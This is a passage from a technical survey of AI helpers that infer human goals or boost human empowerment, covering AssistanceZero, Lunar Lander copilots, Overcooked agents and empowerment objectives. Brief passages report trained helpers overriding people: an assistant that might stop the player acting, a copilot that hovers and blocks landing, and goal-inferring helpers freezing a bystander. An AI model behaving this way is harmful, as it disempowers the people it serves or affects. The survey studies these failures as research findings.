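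Ribeiro and colleagues scored performance from 0, for a random agent, to 1, for the team's original member, and the two versions scored between 0.85 and 1.10. Because the random agent is extremely slow, an agent can take much longer than the original member and still score close to 1. In the larger predator-and-prey game, with a known team but an unknown task, the original member needed 12 steps on average and the random agent needed 458. The two versions took 79 and 59 steps but still scored 0.85 and 0.89. Agents trained in the same two ways but told the task needed only 18 and 16 steps, so most of the delay came from not knowing the task.

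### Learning what a partner can do

Each entry in these libraries combines a partner with a task, so the helper cannot easily apply what it learns about a partner to a new task. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, first presented in July 2026) describes a helper that learns which actions its partner can perform. If a person leaves a bulky object for a robot, they may prefer the robot to carry it, or they may be unable to lift it. Being unable to lift it would also matter in other tasks.

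The researchers supply the goal, the reward, a simulator and a list of possible capabilities, and the helper learns which capabilities the partner has. This amounts to learning part of the dynamics, because the state stays the same when a partner tries something they cannot do.

After each task, the helper updates its estimate in four steps:

1. It samples 500 possible combinations of capabilities.
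2. For each combination, it plans how the team would do the task and simulates the result.
3. It keeps the combinations that produce something close to what really happened.
4. For each capability, it calculates the share of all the combinations kept so far that include it.

If the helper has kept 40 combinations and 36 of them include delivering dishes, it gives that capability a probability of 0.90. When it plans the next task, it assumes the partner has each capability whose probability is above 0.50. The method depends on knowing the goal, because otherwise the helper would have to consider that the partner was trying to do something else.

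In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the estimates were almost perfect after five tasks. The partner could correct the robot whenever their plans conflicted. The share of actions that needed correcting fell from about 75% to less than 30% with a fairly capable partner, and to less than 5% with a less capable one.

The estimates also improved in Overcooked, and the robot gave its simulated partners fewer jobs they could not do. But the number of corrections barely changed for two of the three types of partner. Many plans for making a dish are equally good, so the robot cannot tell which plan a partner will follow just from knowing what they can do.

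The basic method had more trouble with real players. The researchers recorded 225 games by 15 people, each with certain actions disabled. People often departed from the single course of action that the planner predicted, so the basic method typically kept fewer than 10 combinations per task. An extended version simulates up to 50 courses of action for each combination and keeps the combination if any of them is close to what the player did. Its average errors for the three sets of disabled actions were 0.29, 0.39 and 0.27, compared with 0.49, 0.75 and 0.46 for the basic method.

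The extended version's errors are still large. Each error appears to be the share of the ten capabilities that the method got wrong. For two of the three sets, the players lacked three capabilities, so assuming they could do everything would have given an error of 0.30. Tisnikar and colleagues tested both versions only on recorded games, so the results do not show whether better estimates would have helped the players.

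### Predicting a goal from 10<sup>400</sup> possibilities

The Minecraft building game in *AssistanceZero* has far too many possible goals to list in a library. The building area measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each location can contain any of ten block types, including air. The player sees the house plan as a transparent overlay, while the assistant sees only the blocks and the player's actions. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly usually loses 1.

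The assistant can do some jobs with little information, such as digging out a foundation after the player has outlined it, but it needs much more to add the final decorations.

Its neural network takes the history of the game as input and has four outputs:

- The *policy* output gives a probability for each action that the assistant could take.
- The *value* output estimates the total future reward.
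- The *goal* output gives, for each location, the probability of each block type in the finished house.
- The *human-action* output gives a probability for each action that the player might take next.

The first two outputs come from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go. AlphaZero plans by tree search, which requires knowing the result and reward of every move. In the building game, the next state also depends on what the player does, and the reward depends on the hidden plan. The other two outputs predict this missing information.

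The goal output does not need to list complete houses because the reward for placing a block depends on only one location. Suppose the network gives a location a probability of 0.6 for stone, 0.3 for air and 0.1 for wood. Placing stone there earns 1 if the plan has stone, loses 1 if it has air, and earns 0 if it has another kind of block. The expected reward is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

A drawback is that separate probabilities for each location cannot represent a wall being either all stone or all wood. The network can still revise its predictions for the whole wall after the player places the first block.

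### How the search uses the predictions

The assistant chooses its actions by Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation has five steps:

1. It picks an assistant action that has worked well in earlier simulations, or that looks promising and has had few trials.
2. It draws a player action at random, using the probabilities from the human-action output.
3. It works out the next state and adds it to an imagined history.
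4. It estimates the reward by averaging over the goal output.
5. It continues until it reaches a history it has not tried before, where it uses the value output to estimate the rest of the reward. It then uses the total to update the scores of the actions that led there.

The first step picks the assistant action *a* with the highest

*Q*(*h*, *a*) + *c* *π*(*a* | *h*) √*N*(*h*) / (1 + *N*(*h*, *a*))

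Here *h* is the history, *Q* is the average result of the action so far, and *π* is the probability from the policy output. *N*(*h*) is the number of earlier choices at this point, and *N*(*h*, *a*) is the number of those that were action *a*. The second term shrinks as the search repeats an action, which leads the search to try others. *c* sets the weight of this exploration.

The imagined history includes the player's imagined actions, so the goal predictions change during the search. For example, if the imagined player breaks a block that the assistant has placed, the network can assign a higher probability to the block being wrong. The search can therefore account for the value of the information an action would bring, which hindsight planning cannot do.

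The third step relies on supplied knowledge. According to the appendix, the next state is calculated from the two actions, and none of the four outputs predicts it. The search therefore appears to use the game's own rules for moving, placing and breaking blocks. The learned parts concern the goal and the player, although *AssistanceZero* refers to "a learned model of the environment".

The researchers also supplied the reward formula and a dataset of houses that people built in an earlier study, keeping some houses out of training for the tests. The assistant practised in a simulator they wrote, which runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft. The simulator has the plan of each house, so it can provide the correct answer for training the goal output. The listed settings amount to about 8 million time steps, far more than real players could provide, so the assistant trained with a simulated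 player.

### Results in simulation

The table gives averages over 1,000 games with houses that the assistants had not seen in training. The simulated player was a neural network that imitated recorded human behaviour. PPO is a widely used model-free learning method.

| Assistant | Part of the house built by the assistant | Blocks placed or broken by the player | Part of the house completed |
|---|---|---|---|
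| None | – | 200 | 70.8% |
| PPO with memory | 0.0% | 203 | 71.6% |
| PPO without memory | 2.2% | 200 | 72.4% |
| PPO rewarded for its own actions only | 3.5% | 200 | 74.0% |
| PPO with extra training in choosing blocks | 7.2% | 191 | 74.1% |
| Learned predictions with search | 27.0% | 158 | 79.8% |

The researchers think PPO did poorly because its reward signal was too noisy. The reward depended partly on the player's actions, and even a sensible guess about the house could turn out to be wrong. Early in training, the assistant was usually wrong when it placed or broke a block, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could teach an assistant to stop the player from acting so that it can do the work itself.

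Training the best PPO assistant to also predict the goal reduced the share of the house it built from 7.2% to 2.8%. Predicting the house was apparently not enough without a search that used the predictions to choose actions.

However, the trained assistant did not need the search to play well. When the researchers turned the search off and used only the policy output, the assistant still built 27.3% of the house. During training, the policy output had learned to copy the better actions that the search produced, so the finished assistant can act directly from its observations, much like one trained without a model.

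### Which simulated player to train with

An assistant trained with an unrealistic simulated player may fail with real people. The researchers compared eight simulated players, all of which could see the plan of the house. Two learned only to maximise reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. PPO included a bonus for randomness, which made its player approximately noisily rational.

Three other players imitated people. The researchers had recorded 18 games by five people, nine played alone and nine with an experienced Minecraft player as the assistant. They trained one imitator on the solo games, one on the assisted games and one on all 18. The last three players used *piKL*, a method that adds a search for high reward to an imitator. A setting in the search controls how closely the player keeps to the imitated behaviour.

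The table shows the two reward-based players and the versions of the other players that used all 18 games. *Cross entropy* measures how poorly a model predicts people's actions. The figures here are for people building alone.

| Simulated player | Cross entropy | House completed after 10 minutes | House completed after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reward only, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
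| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

If the researchers used natural logarithms, a cross entropy of 1.98 means that the model typically gave a probability of about 14% to the action the person took. For the AlphaZero player, the figure would be about 0.1%. The reward-based players were also much faster than people. The imitators predicted individual actions best, but their small errors accumulated over a game and made them much slower than people. Adding search brought their speed close to that of people and made their predictions only slightly worse.

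The researchers then trained an assistant with each simulated player and tested each assistant with all eight players. The assistants trained with the reward-based players did worst overall, and those trained with the piKL players did best. This is evidence against relying on a noisily rational model in a long task with more than 20,000 possible actions. It also shows that a little human data can be enough to improve on such a model, since the piKL player used recordings of only five people.

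### The Minecraft assistant with real players

For the final comparison, the researchers trained the assistant with the piKL player that used all 18 games and compared it with an assistant that learned by imitation. The imitation assistant first learned to predict a simulated player's actions in 10,000 generated games, without seeing the plans of the houses. It then learned to copy the human assistant in the recorded games.

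With the piKL player, the imitation assistant built 2.9% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 241. The assistant with learned predictions built 26.0% and reduced them to 179.

In a study that followed, sixteen people each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with each of the two trained assistants, and with a human expert who could not see the plan. The participants were not told which assistant was which. They rated the assistants' helpfulness on a five-point scale.

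| Assistant | Average helpfulness | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by imitation | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| Learned predictions with search | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

With the search-trained assistant, people placed and broke significantly fewer blocks than they did alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would remove the others.

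The imitation assistant's low rating does not rule out imitation as a method. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings, but they had only nine games in which a human assistant demonstrated how to help. The other assistant had the simulator's rules and millions of practice steps.

### Language models as a source of missing knowledge

A dataset of houses covers the goals in a building game reasonably well, but no dataset covers everything a person might want at home. Language models have been trained on descriptions of many everyday activities, so they can suggest goals that a developer did not list. The helper can then use Bayes' rule to test these suggestions against the person's behaviour.

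In the earlier kitchen example, a person walks two steps left along the corridor and opens a fridge that the developer forgot. If a language model had suggested the fridge as a goal with a starting probability of 0.10, the pot and the shelf would each start at 0.45. The two steps fit the fridge and the pot equally well, and with *β* = 1 they raise the fridge's probability to 0.18. If opening the fridge takes as much effort as a step, the formula gives this action a probability of 0.79 for someone who wants the fridge and 0.24 for someone with either of the other goals. Seeing the person open the fridge therefore raises the probability that it is the goal to 0.41.

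A suggestion that doesn't fit the person's behaviour soon loses probability in the same way, so a few bad suggestions add some computation but otherwise do little harm.

*Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies a related problem, in which a robot has to use what a person has done to interpret an ambiguous request. In the paper's example, someone who has been putting books into a box asks, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" The robot should infer that the person means a book.

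Wan and colleagues trained small language models to identify the person's intention first and then choose the robot's actions. The models learned from examples that included the correct intention. On average, they completed 64.5% of the test tasks in a simulated household described in text. They did better than models that went straight from the request to the actions, and better than GPT-4 instructed to reason step by step. GPT-4 also did better when it inferred the intention first. The researchers allow for an ordinary planner in the final stage, but their trained models predicted the actions directly. Language models have improved so much since then that we can infer little about current ones from the comparison with GPT-4.

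A language model can also suggest how a partner is likely to behave. In 2024, Cross and colleagues built an agent that writes guesses about its partner's strategy in ordinary language and refines them during the game. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (August 2026) compares its own method with an agent of this kind. In its method, the language model chooses the helper's next job, and a separate calculation estimates which skill from a fixed list the partner is using.

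The calculation is a form of inverse planning. It assumes the partner would carry out each skill the way the helper does, and its prior comes from the skills the partner seems to have used earlier in the game. The language model receives the resulting probabilities to use in planning.

The helper also uses these probabilities to notice when its view of the partner is wrong. Before each update, it checks how likely the partner's latest moves are under its current best guess. If they are very unlikely, and the guess had been stable and confident, the helper can interrupt its current job and ask the language model for a new plan. It has to check before the update because afterwards the belief may have shifted to a skill that explains the moves, hiding the contradiction.

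In tests with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, this reduced how often the helper continued with a job that no longer fitted despite having correctly identified its partner's skill. With simpler rules for deciding when to replan, the helper could earn a similar reward, but it replanned more than 100 times per game, roughly a hundred times as often. The method still cannot identify a skill that is not on the list.

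Language models can also supply the dynamics, by turning a written description of a game into a program that takes a state and a joint action and returns the next state. A planner can run a tree search on this program as it would on the game's own code. The developer can test the program by comparing its predictions for recorded moves with what happened, and can show the language model each specific mistake so that it can correct the program.

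This kind of test finds only errors that affect the recorded moves. In the kitchen with blunt knives, a program that lets knives chop food would fail if the recordings showed someone trying to chop with one, but it would pass if everyone had used the machine by the door. The planner might then send the helper to a knife because that looks like a shortcut in the program. To guard against this, the helper could keep several programs that agree with the recordings and give each a probability, as ATPO does with its models. A failed attempt to chop lettuce with a knife would reduce the probability of every program in which knives work.

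## Training a helper directly, without planning from an explicit model

A planner can't use a library of models, or a program written by a language model, until someone or something has described how the world works. Developers who train a helper directly skip that description. They give a neural network whatever the helper can observe, including the person's actions, and adjust the network until its responses earn a high reward. The trained helper doesn't need a list of goals or a planner.

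Reddy and colleagues give two reasons for training a helper directly, besides the difficulty of modelling the dynamics. People often want things that are hard to specify but easy to evaluate, such as a good place to land a drone. They also make systematic mistakes, which can mislead a helper that infers goals from a fixed partner model. A network can learn what a particular person's inputs tend to mean, mistakes included. It receives those inputs alongside its other sensor readings, and they carry information about a goal that only the person knows.

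### Sharing control with a pilot

The network in Reddy and colleagues' method receives the state of the vehicle and the control the person is pressing. For each possible action, it estimates *Q*, the long-run value that inverse planning also uses. It learns these estimates by *Q-learning*, which adjusts the estimate after each action towards the reward received plus the estimated value of the best next action. The method observes the next state directly, so it never needs the probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*).

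The reward has two parts:

*R* = *R*<sub>general</sub> + *R*<sub>feedback</sub>

The developer writes *R*<sub>general</sub>, which covers what everyone wants, such as not tipping over. *R*<sub>feedback</sub> depends on the person's private goal. The helper doesn't know its formula and only receives its value, which could be as little as one button press per attempt to indicate success or failure.

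A helper that always took the action with the highest estimated value would often override the person, who would then find it hard to steer by watching the results. The method therefore picks the action closest to the person's input from among those that are good enough. An action *a* is good enough if

*Q*(*a*) − *Q*<sub>min</sub> ≥ (1 − *α*) × (*Q*<sub>max</sub> − *Q*<sub>min</sub>)

Suppose the available actions have values of 0, 2, 7 and 10. With *α* = 0.6, any action worth at least 4 is acceptable. If the person chooses the action worth 7, the helper carries it out, but if they choose the one worth 2, it substitutes the most similar acceptable action. At *α* = 0 the helper always takes the best action, and at *α* = 1 it always obeys.

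Most of the tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. The pilot can see the flags, but the assistant, which the researchers call the copilot, cannot. The table shows results with simulated pilots. The laggy pilot is slow to change its action, the noisy pilot sometimes takes the wrong action, and the signalling pilot fires its side thrusters towards the landing site but never uses the main engine.

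| Simulated pilot | Landings alone | Landings with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 15% | 29% | 75% | 19% |
| Noisy | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |
| Signalling | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |
| None (copilot flies alone) | – | 3% | – | 16% |

The copilot landed correctly only 3% of the time without a pilot, so it must have used the pilots' inputs to find the site. What it learned also depended on the pilot it trained with. In a separate test, a copilot trained with the signalling pilot helped that pilot land 46% of the time, while copilots trained with other pilots, or with none, did so at most 10% of the time. The network had in effect learned a model of its partner, but nobody could read that model or change it separately from the rest of the network.

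Twelve people then flew 30 attempts alone and 30 with a copilot, which was trained first without a pilot and then further on each participant's flights. The researchers had made the spacecraft's legs sturdier because the standard game was too hard for people. Every participant landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less with the copilot. Participants found that it was good at preventing crashes but somewhat inconsistent, and that it stabilised the spacecraft too aggressively, which slowed the descent.

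Four people also flew a real quadrotor. They had to land it on a pad with its camera pointing at one of four objects, and the copilot was not told which. People rarely reached the pad alone but consistently did so with the copilot. This is weaker evidence that the copilot inferred anything, because the researchers set *α* to 1 when the person was pressing a key and to 0 otherwise. The copilot therefore followed every command and flew by itself only when the person let go. People turned the camera towards the object first, then let the copilot fly to the pad, whose position it already had.

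Reddy and colleagues also built a version for cases where the possible landing sites and a reasonable partner model are available. It inferred the intended site with Bayes' rule and gave the result to the network. With the laggy pilot, this version did better than the one that received only the raw controls, and the researchers recommend it whenever the partner model is approximately right.

### Why practice with copies fails

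Training with people is slow, so developers of game partners mostly use simulated players. The method that needs the fewest resources is *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Self-play has produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues explain in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* why this success does not extend to cooperation. In a competitive game, an agent that expects a perfect opponent chooses the branch with the best guaranteed score. In their example, that branch guarantees 3 points, and the agent gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, an agent that expects a perfect partner chooses the branch where the two could earn 8. If the partner makes a mistake there, they get 1, the worst possible result.

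Agents that train together can also settle on private conventions. In the card game Hanabi, such agents learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a meaning that a human partner would be unlikely to guess.

The researchers tested this in Overcooked, where two cooks put onions in pots and deliver the soup. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens, then trained networks to imitate the players. They used one imitator as a practice partner and another, trained on different recordings, as a stand-in for a human in the tests. An agent that practised with the first imitator did much better with the second than agents trained by self-play did.

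The researchers also built a planner that computed a nearly optimal joint plan and revised it after every move, but it had the same problem. It did very well with a copy of itself and badly with the imitator, partly because it planned for a faster partner. It did well when it had an exact model of its partner. When it used the first imitator as its model but played with the second, it got stuck in loops, whereas the trained agent coped with the same mismatch. The comparison is a little unfair to planning, because the researchers had to remove all randomness from the planner's human models to keep the computation manageable.

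Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with an imitator scored significantly higher overall than the agents trained without human data. It scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied with the best alternative in the other two. The gap was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the other agents' habits.

Some of those habits were easy to see. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one and waited there for a soup while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they walked in only one direction and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way.

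### Practising with many partners in many kitchens

An agent that fails because it has met only one kind of partner could practise with several. Carroll and colleagues also trained a population of agents with one another, but these agents did as poorly with people as those trained by self-play. The method regularly replaced the weakest agents with copies of the strongest, which may have left them all with very similar habits.

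In *fictitious co-play*, a later method, developers train several partner agents separately by self-play, starting each from different random settings, and save copies from early, middle and late in training. They then train a new agent to play with all of these copies. The separately trained partners develop different conventions, and the early copies stand in for beginners. Other methods give the partners an extra reward for behaving differently from one another.

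These methods still usually train a separate agent for each kitchen. An agent that has seen only one kitchen can learn fixed routes instead of how to cook, so what it learned is of little use when the pots move. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that practice in arbitrary kitchens might also help agents work with unfamiliar partners, because the agents would have to learn more general ways to cooperate. In 2025, Jha and colleagues trained a self-play agent this way and found that it worked better with people. They also tried varying the partners at the same time, but standard networks performed poorly.

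Zhang and colleagues later made the combination work. They call their method Cross-Environment Co-Play, and it has two stages.

1. **Train the partners.** Several agents learn separately by self-play in kitchens that a program generates at random. The researchers save each one at early, middle and late stages of training. Six agents and their saved copies form the practice population.
2. **Train the helper.** A new agent practises with these partners, which no longer learn, in further random kitchens.

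The helper's network compresses what it has seen so far into a list of numbers, *z*. One part of the network uses *z* to choose an action. Another part uses *z* and that action to predict the next state, and training penalises errors in the prediction:

objective = expected reward − *λ* × prediction error

The next state depends on the rules of the kitchen and on what the partner does, so *z* must contain information about both. The constant *λ* sets how much prediction matters. When the researchers removed the prediction task, the helper cooperated less well with unfamiliar partners.

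They first tested the method in a simple game where two agents must meet at one of two goals. Agents trained with fixed goal locations failed when the goals moved. Jha and colleagues' method worked with new locations, but when the partner was also new, it scored only about half as much as Cross-Environment Co-Play.

The researchers tested the agents in Overcooked's five standard kitchens and in 100 generated ones. Cross-Environment Co-Play had not trained in any of them. The single-kitchen methods had trained separately in each standard kitchen, but when paired with unfamiliar agents there, they scored lower on average than Cross-Environment Co-Play. In the 100 generated kitchens, the single-kitchen methods achieved almost nothing, and Cross-Environment Co-Play also beat Jha and colleagues' agent.

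In the final test, the researchers assigned each of 73 people to one of two standard kitchens, where they played one short game with each of six agents in random order. Teams with the new agent scored significantly higher than teams with any of the other five. Participants also rated the new agent more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. However, no people played in the 100 generated kitchens, so the evidence for those comes only from pairs of artificial agents.

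Partner variety alone does not seem to explain the advantage. The researchers measured how much behavior varied within each method's population of partners in the standard kitchens. Their population scored 0.30, close to the 0.31 for fictitious co-play and below the 0.43 for a method designed to produce diverse partners.

### What the network learned about its partners

The helper was not given its partners' skill levels. Zhang and colleagues tested whether *z* encoded skill by training a simple classifier to predict from *z* whether a partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. The classifier's accuracy was better than chance and improved as a game went on. The classifier could not do this with the internal values of Jha and colleagues' agent.

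The researchers then applied the same classifier to games with people. The people it classed as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the relationship was weak. The helper's predictions of the next state also matched people's movements better than chance, especially for people who scored well.

The helper acts on what it has learned. In one situation, it holds an onion near a pot that contains one onion, while a pot farther away contains two. A soup needs three onions. With a skilled partner, the helper usually drops its onion in the nearer pot and relies on the partner to add the last one. With a beginner, it more often takes the onion to the farther pot, which ensures that at least one soup starts cooking.

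This is a kind of inference, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that *z* captures a partner's broad level of ability and not their specific intentions. Overcooked also gives everyone the same goal, to deliver as many soups as possible, so the test does not show whether a network trained this way would infer that one person wants soup and another wants salad.

"New environment" also has a narrow meaning here. Zhang and colleagues describe their partners as "grounded in varied dynamics", but by their own definition all the kitchens have the same dynamics and reward, and differ only in their starting layout. A pot in a new place still cooks three onions into a soup. The experiment doesn't include a change in the rules, such as the blunt knives in the earlier example.

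### Empowerment: helping without inferring a goal

All of these agents learn from a reward for the task. A helper can instead learn to increase the person's *empowerment*, which measures how much influence their actions have over what happens next. This helper doesn't need to infer what the person wants, because it makes more outcomes available and leaves the choice to them.

The usual definition of the empowerment of a state *s* is

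*E*(*s*) = max<sub>*p*(*A*)</sub> [ *H*(*S*<sub>*T*</sub> | *s*) − *H*(*S*<sub>*T*</sub> | *A*, *s*) ]

*A* is a sequence of the person's actions, *S*<sub>*T*</sub> is the state after *T* steps, and *H* is entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Dragan's car also uses. The first entropy is large when many outcomes are possible. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known, and subtracting it excludes variation due to luck. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose their actions. If actions have no random effects, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach.

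Suppose a person is in a kitchen where they can reach four places in the time allowed, and a closed door leads to a pantry with four more. With the door closed, their empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits. If the helper opens the door, they can reach eight places, and their empowerment rises to log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits. So the helper should open the door, even though it doesn't know what the person wants. Opening a second door to the same pantry would add nothing. If the helper carried the person to a pantry shelf, the person's empowerment during the trip would be 0, because their actions wouldn't affect where they ended up.

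*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) first compared this idea with goal inference in a grid where blocks trapped a simulated person. The helper could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal. The table shows the results when four blocks surrounded the person in the centre of the grid. The average number of steps excludes failed attempts.

| Helper's method | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
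|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two listed goals including the true one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two listed goals, true one missing | 55% | 3.30 |
| Goal inference, every space listed as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |
| Helper told the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference worked better than empowerment when the list of possible goals was short and correct. When the list was wrong or very long, the goal-inference helper sometimes put a block on the true goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the helper no further evidence, so neither moved again. The empowerment helper never had this problem, but it was slower because it also cleared paths the person didn't need.

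Du and colleagues then tested the idea with 20 people in Lunar Lander, using a copilot like the one Reddy and colleagues had built. Exact empowerment takes too long to calculate during a game, so they used a rough substitute. From the current state, the computer simulated 10 sequences of random actions and measured how widely the final positions spread. It added a small multiple of this spread to the copilot's reward as a bonus. People landed successfully in 33% of attempts with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the bonus. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot trained with the bonus made parts of the task easier.

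The bonus led the copilot to keep the spacecraft slow and stable, although nobody had programmed it to do so. With too much weight on the bonus, the copilot hovered and prevented the person from landing, because a hovering craft can still go in many directions and landing gives that up.

### Learning empowerment, and its connection to reward

Simulating random actions becomes less useful in more complicated worlds, where random actions rarely accomplish anything. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) replaced the simulations with a learned estimate. They also switched to *effective empowerment*, which measures the influence of the actions the person actually takes rather than of the best possible mixture of actions. If people in the kitchen go only to the stove or the sink, equally often, their effective empowerment is 1 bit, even with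 all eight places open to them. If they always took the same action, it would be 0, so the method needs people whose behaviour varies.

The method repeats three steps:

1. The helper and the person act together, and the computer stores what happens.
2. A network learns to distinguish the states that really followed a moment from states that followed other moments. It makes one estimate using the person's action and another without it.
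3. The helper learns by trial and error, with the difference between the two estimates as its reward.

The difference approximates

log [ P(future state | *s*, *a*<sub>R</sub>, *a*<sub>H</sub>) / P(future state | *s*, *a*<sub>R</sub>) ]

where *a*<sub>R</sub> is the helper's action and *a*<sub>H</sub> the person's. It is high when knowing what the person did makes the future much easier to predict. The method needs no goal list, no task reward and no formula for the dynamics.

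In the grid with two blocks, this helper did about as well as Du and colleagues' helper but learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did much better, while Du and colleagues' helper did worse than one that acted at random. The table shows average rewards in Overcooked with a simulated person who imitated human play. The reward-inference helper first estimated the person's reward from their behaviour.

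| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random helper is the more informative comparison because the other two methods did no better in most cases. The gain over random help was 21% to 40%. The experiments included no real people and no agents trained on the Overcooked reward itself.

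Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and the reward that people receive:

√*E* ≤ (*β* / *e*) × *J*

*E* is the helper's total effective empowerment objective, *β* is the person's rationality in the noisily rational model, *e* is about 2.718, and *J* is the person's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1. If *β* is 1 and *E* is 0.04, the average reward must be at least 0.2 × 2.718, or about 0.54. Raising *E* to 0.09 would raise this minimum to about 0.82.

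The proof assumes that the helper looks far enough into the future, that the person could eventually reach every state, and that the person is noisily rational. Its most demanding assumption is that rewards are uniformly distributed over states, so that before the helper sees anything, every state is equally likely to be one that people want. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) repeats this condition when using the result. Real kitchens don't satisfy it, because far more people want a cooked meal than want onions on the floor. Myers and colleagues note that other distributions would work with a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. But someone would then have to supply or learn that distribution, which is much of what a goal list with starting probabilities provides.

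The result also holds on average over all possible rewards, so it gives no guarantee for a particular person. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will then have fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but a helper should not try to stop them from having the child.

### Later results and objections

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code. They used a language model to judge how predictable each next stretch of text was in programs that people had written. The assistant learned to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer would have a real choice to make. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred it to a standard assistant. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they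 had accepted. The training used only existing text, without human ratings or inferred goals.

A helper that increases one person's options may reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to small grid worlds in which a helper moves boxes for its user. They counted how often the trained helper left the bystander with less empowerment than a helper that acted at random did.

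| What the helper can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% of layouts | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The problem affects both approaches, and goal inference did significantly worse when the helper was powerful. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring helper treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander. The empowerment-based helper had less reason to do this because its calculation already assumed the bystander would move at random.

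They also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective. In 106 layouts where the original helper had harmed the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward, and the mathematics doesn't determine how much weight to give each person.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also objects that the standard measure does not specify how to combine the empowerment of several people. The measure also ignores whether people attain their goals and how limited their reasoning is. For example, eight open doors are of little use to someone who can't work out where they lead. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a different measure, based on people's ability to pursue diverse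 goals, that also takes inequality into account. Its algorithms compute or learn this measure from a supplied world model, so avoiding these objections may again require a model.

### Where the model is hidden

"Model-free" describes only how an algorithm learns. Most of these helpers still trained in a simulator, which is an environment model in the form of a program.

Cross-Environment Co-Play trained each agent for 3 billion steps, enough for 15 million games of the length its human participants played. This much practice was possible only because someone had already written the rules of Overcooked into a fast simulator, which a tree-search planner could also use. The main difference is that a planner does much of its computation during the game, while a trained helper does almost all of it beforehand. CAPIR also solves its subtasks before play begins.

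With direct training, the developer doesn't need to write out any probabilities, and the trained helper can react quickly even when there are too many states to search. The helper can also make up for a poor simulator by learning from experience. The quadrotor's copilot first trained in a simulation that treated the drone as a single point with no outside forces, which would have been too crude for a method that needed exact dynamics. It then learned further from real flights.

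If a helper trains only in a simulator, its policy will reflect the simulator's errors. A helper trained in kitchens where knives cut lettuce would have learned nothing about chopping machines. A developer could correct that rule directly in a planner, but for a trained helper they would have to change the simulator and train again, which takes about a day for each stage of Cross-Environment Co-Play.

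Direct training also still uses a model of the partner. Carroll and colleagues put their imitator inside the simulator and treated its choices as part of the dynamics. Zhang and colleagues used artificial partners instead of human recordings, which relies on people behaving enough like some mixture of those partners.

Somebody must also supply a reward. In Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues added small rewards for useful steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, and gradually removed them during training. Du and colleagues' Lunar Lander copilot received its empowerment bonus on top of a reward for landing at the right site. In Reddy and colleagues' studies, the feedback also depended on knowledge of the goal. The game set the landing site, and the experimenter who judged the quadrotor's landings knew which object the person had to film. A person with a goal of their own would have to give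 that feedback themselves, repeatedly, while the helper learned.

A helper can learn from recordings of people instead of from a simulator and a reward, but it then depends on what the recordings contain. Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant learned from finished programs, and Xu and colleagues' workbench robot learned from demonstrations of the chair task.

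## Can goals be inferred when dynamics and rewards are unknown?

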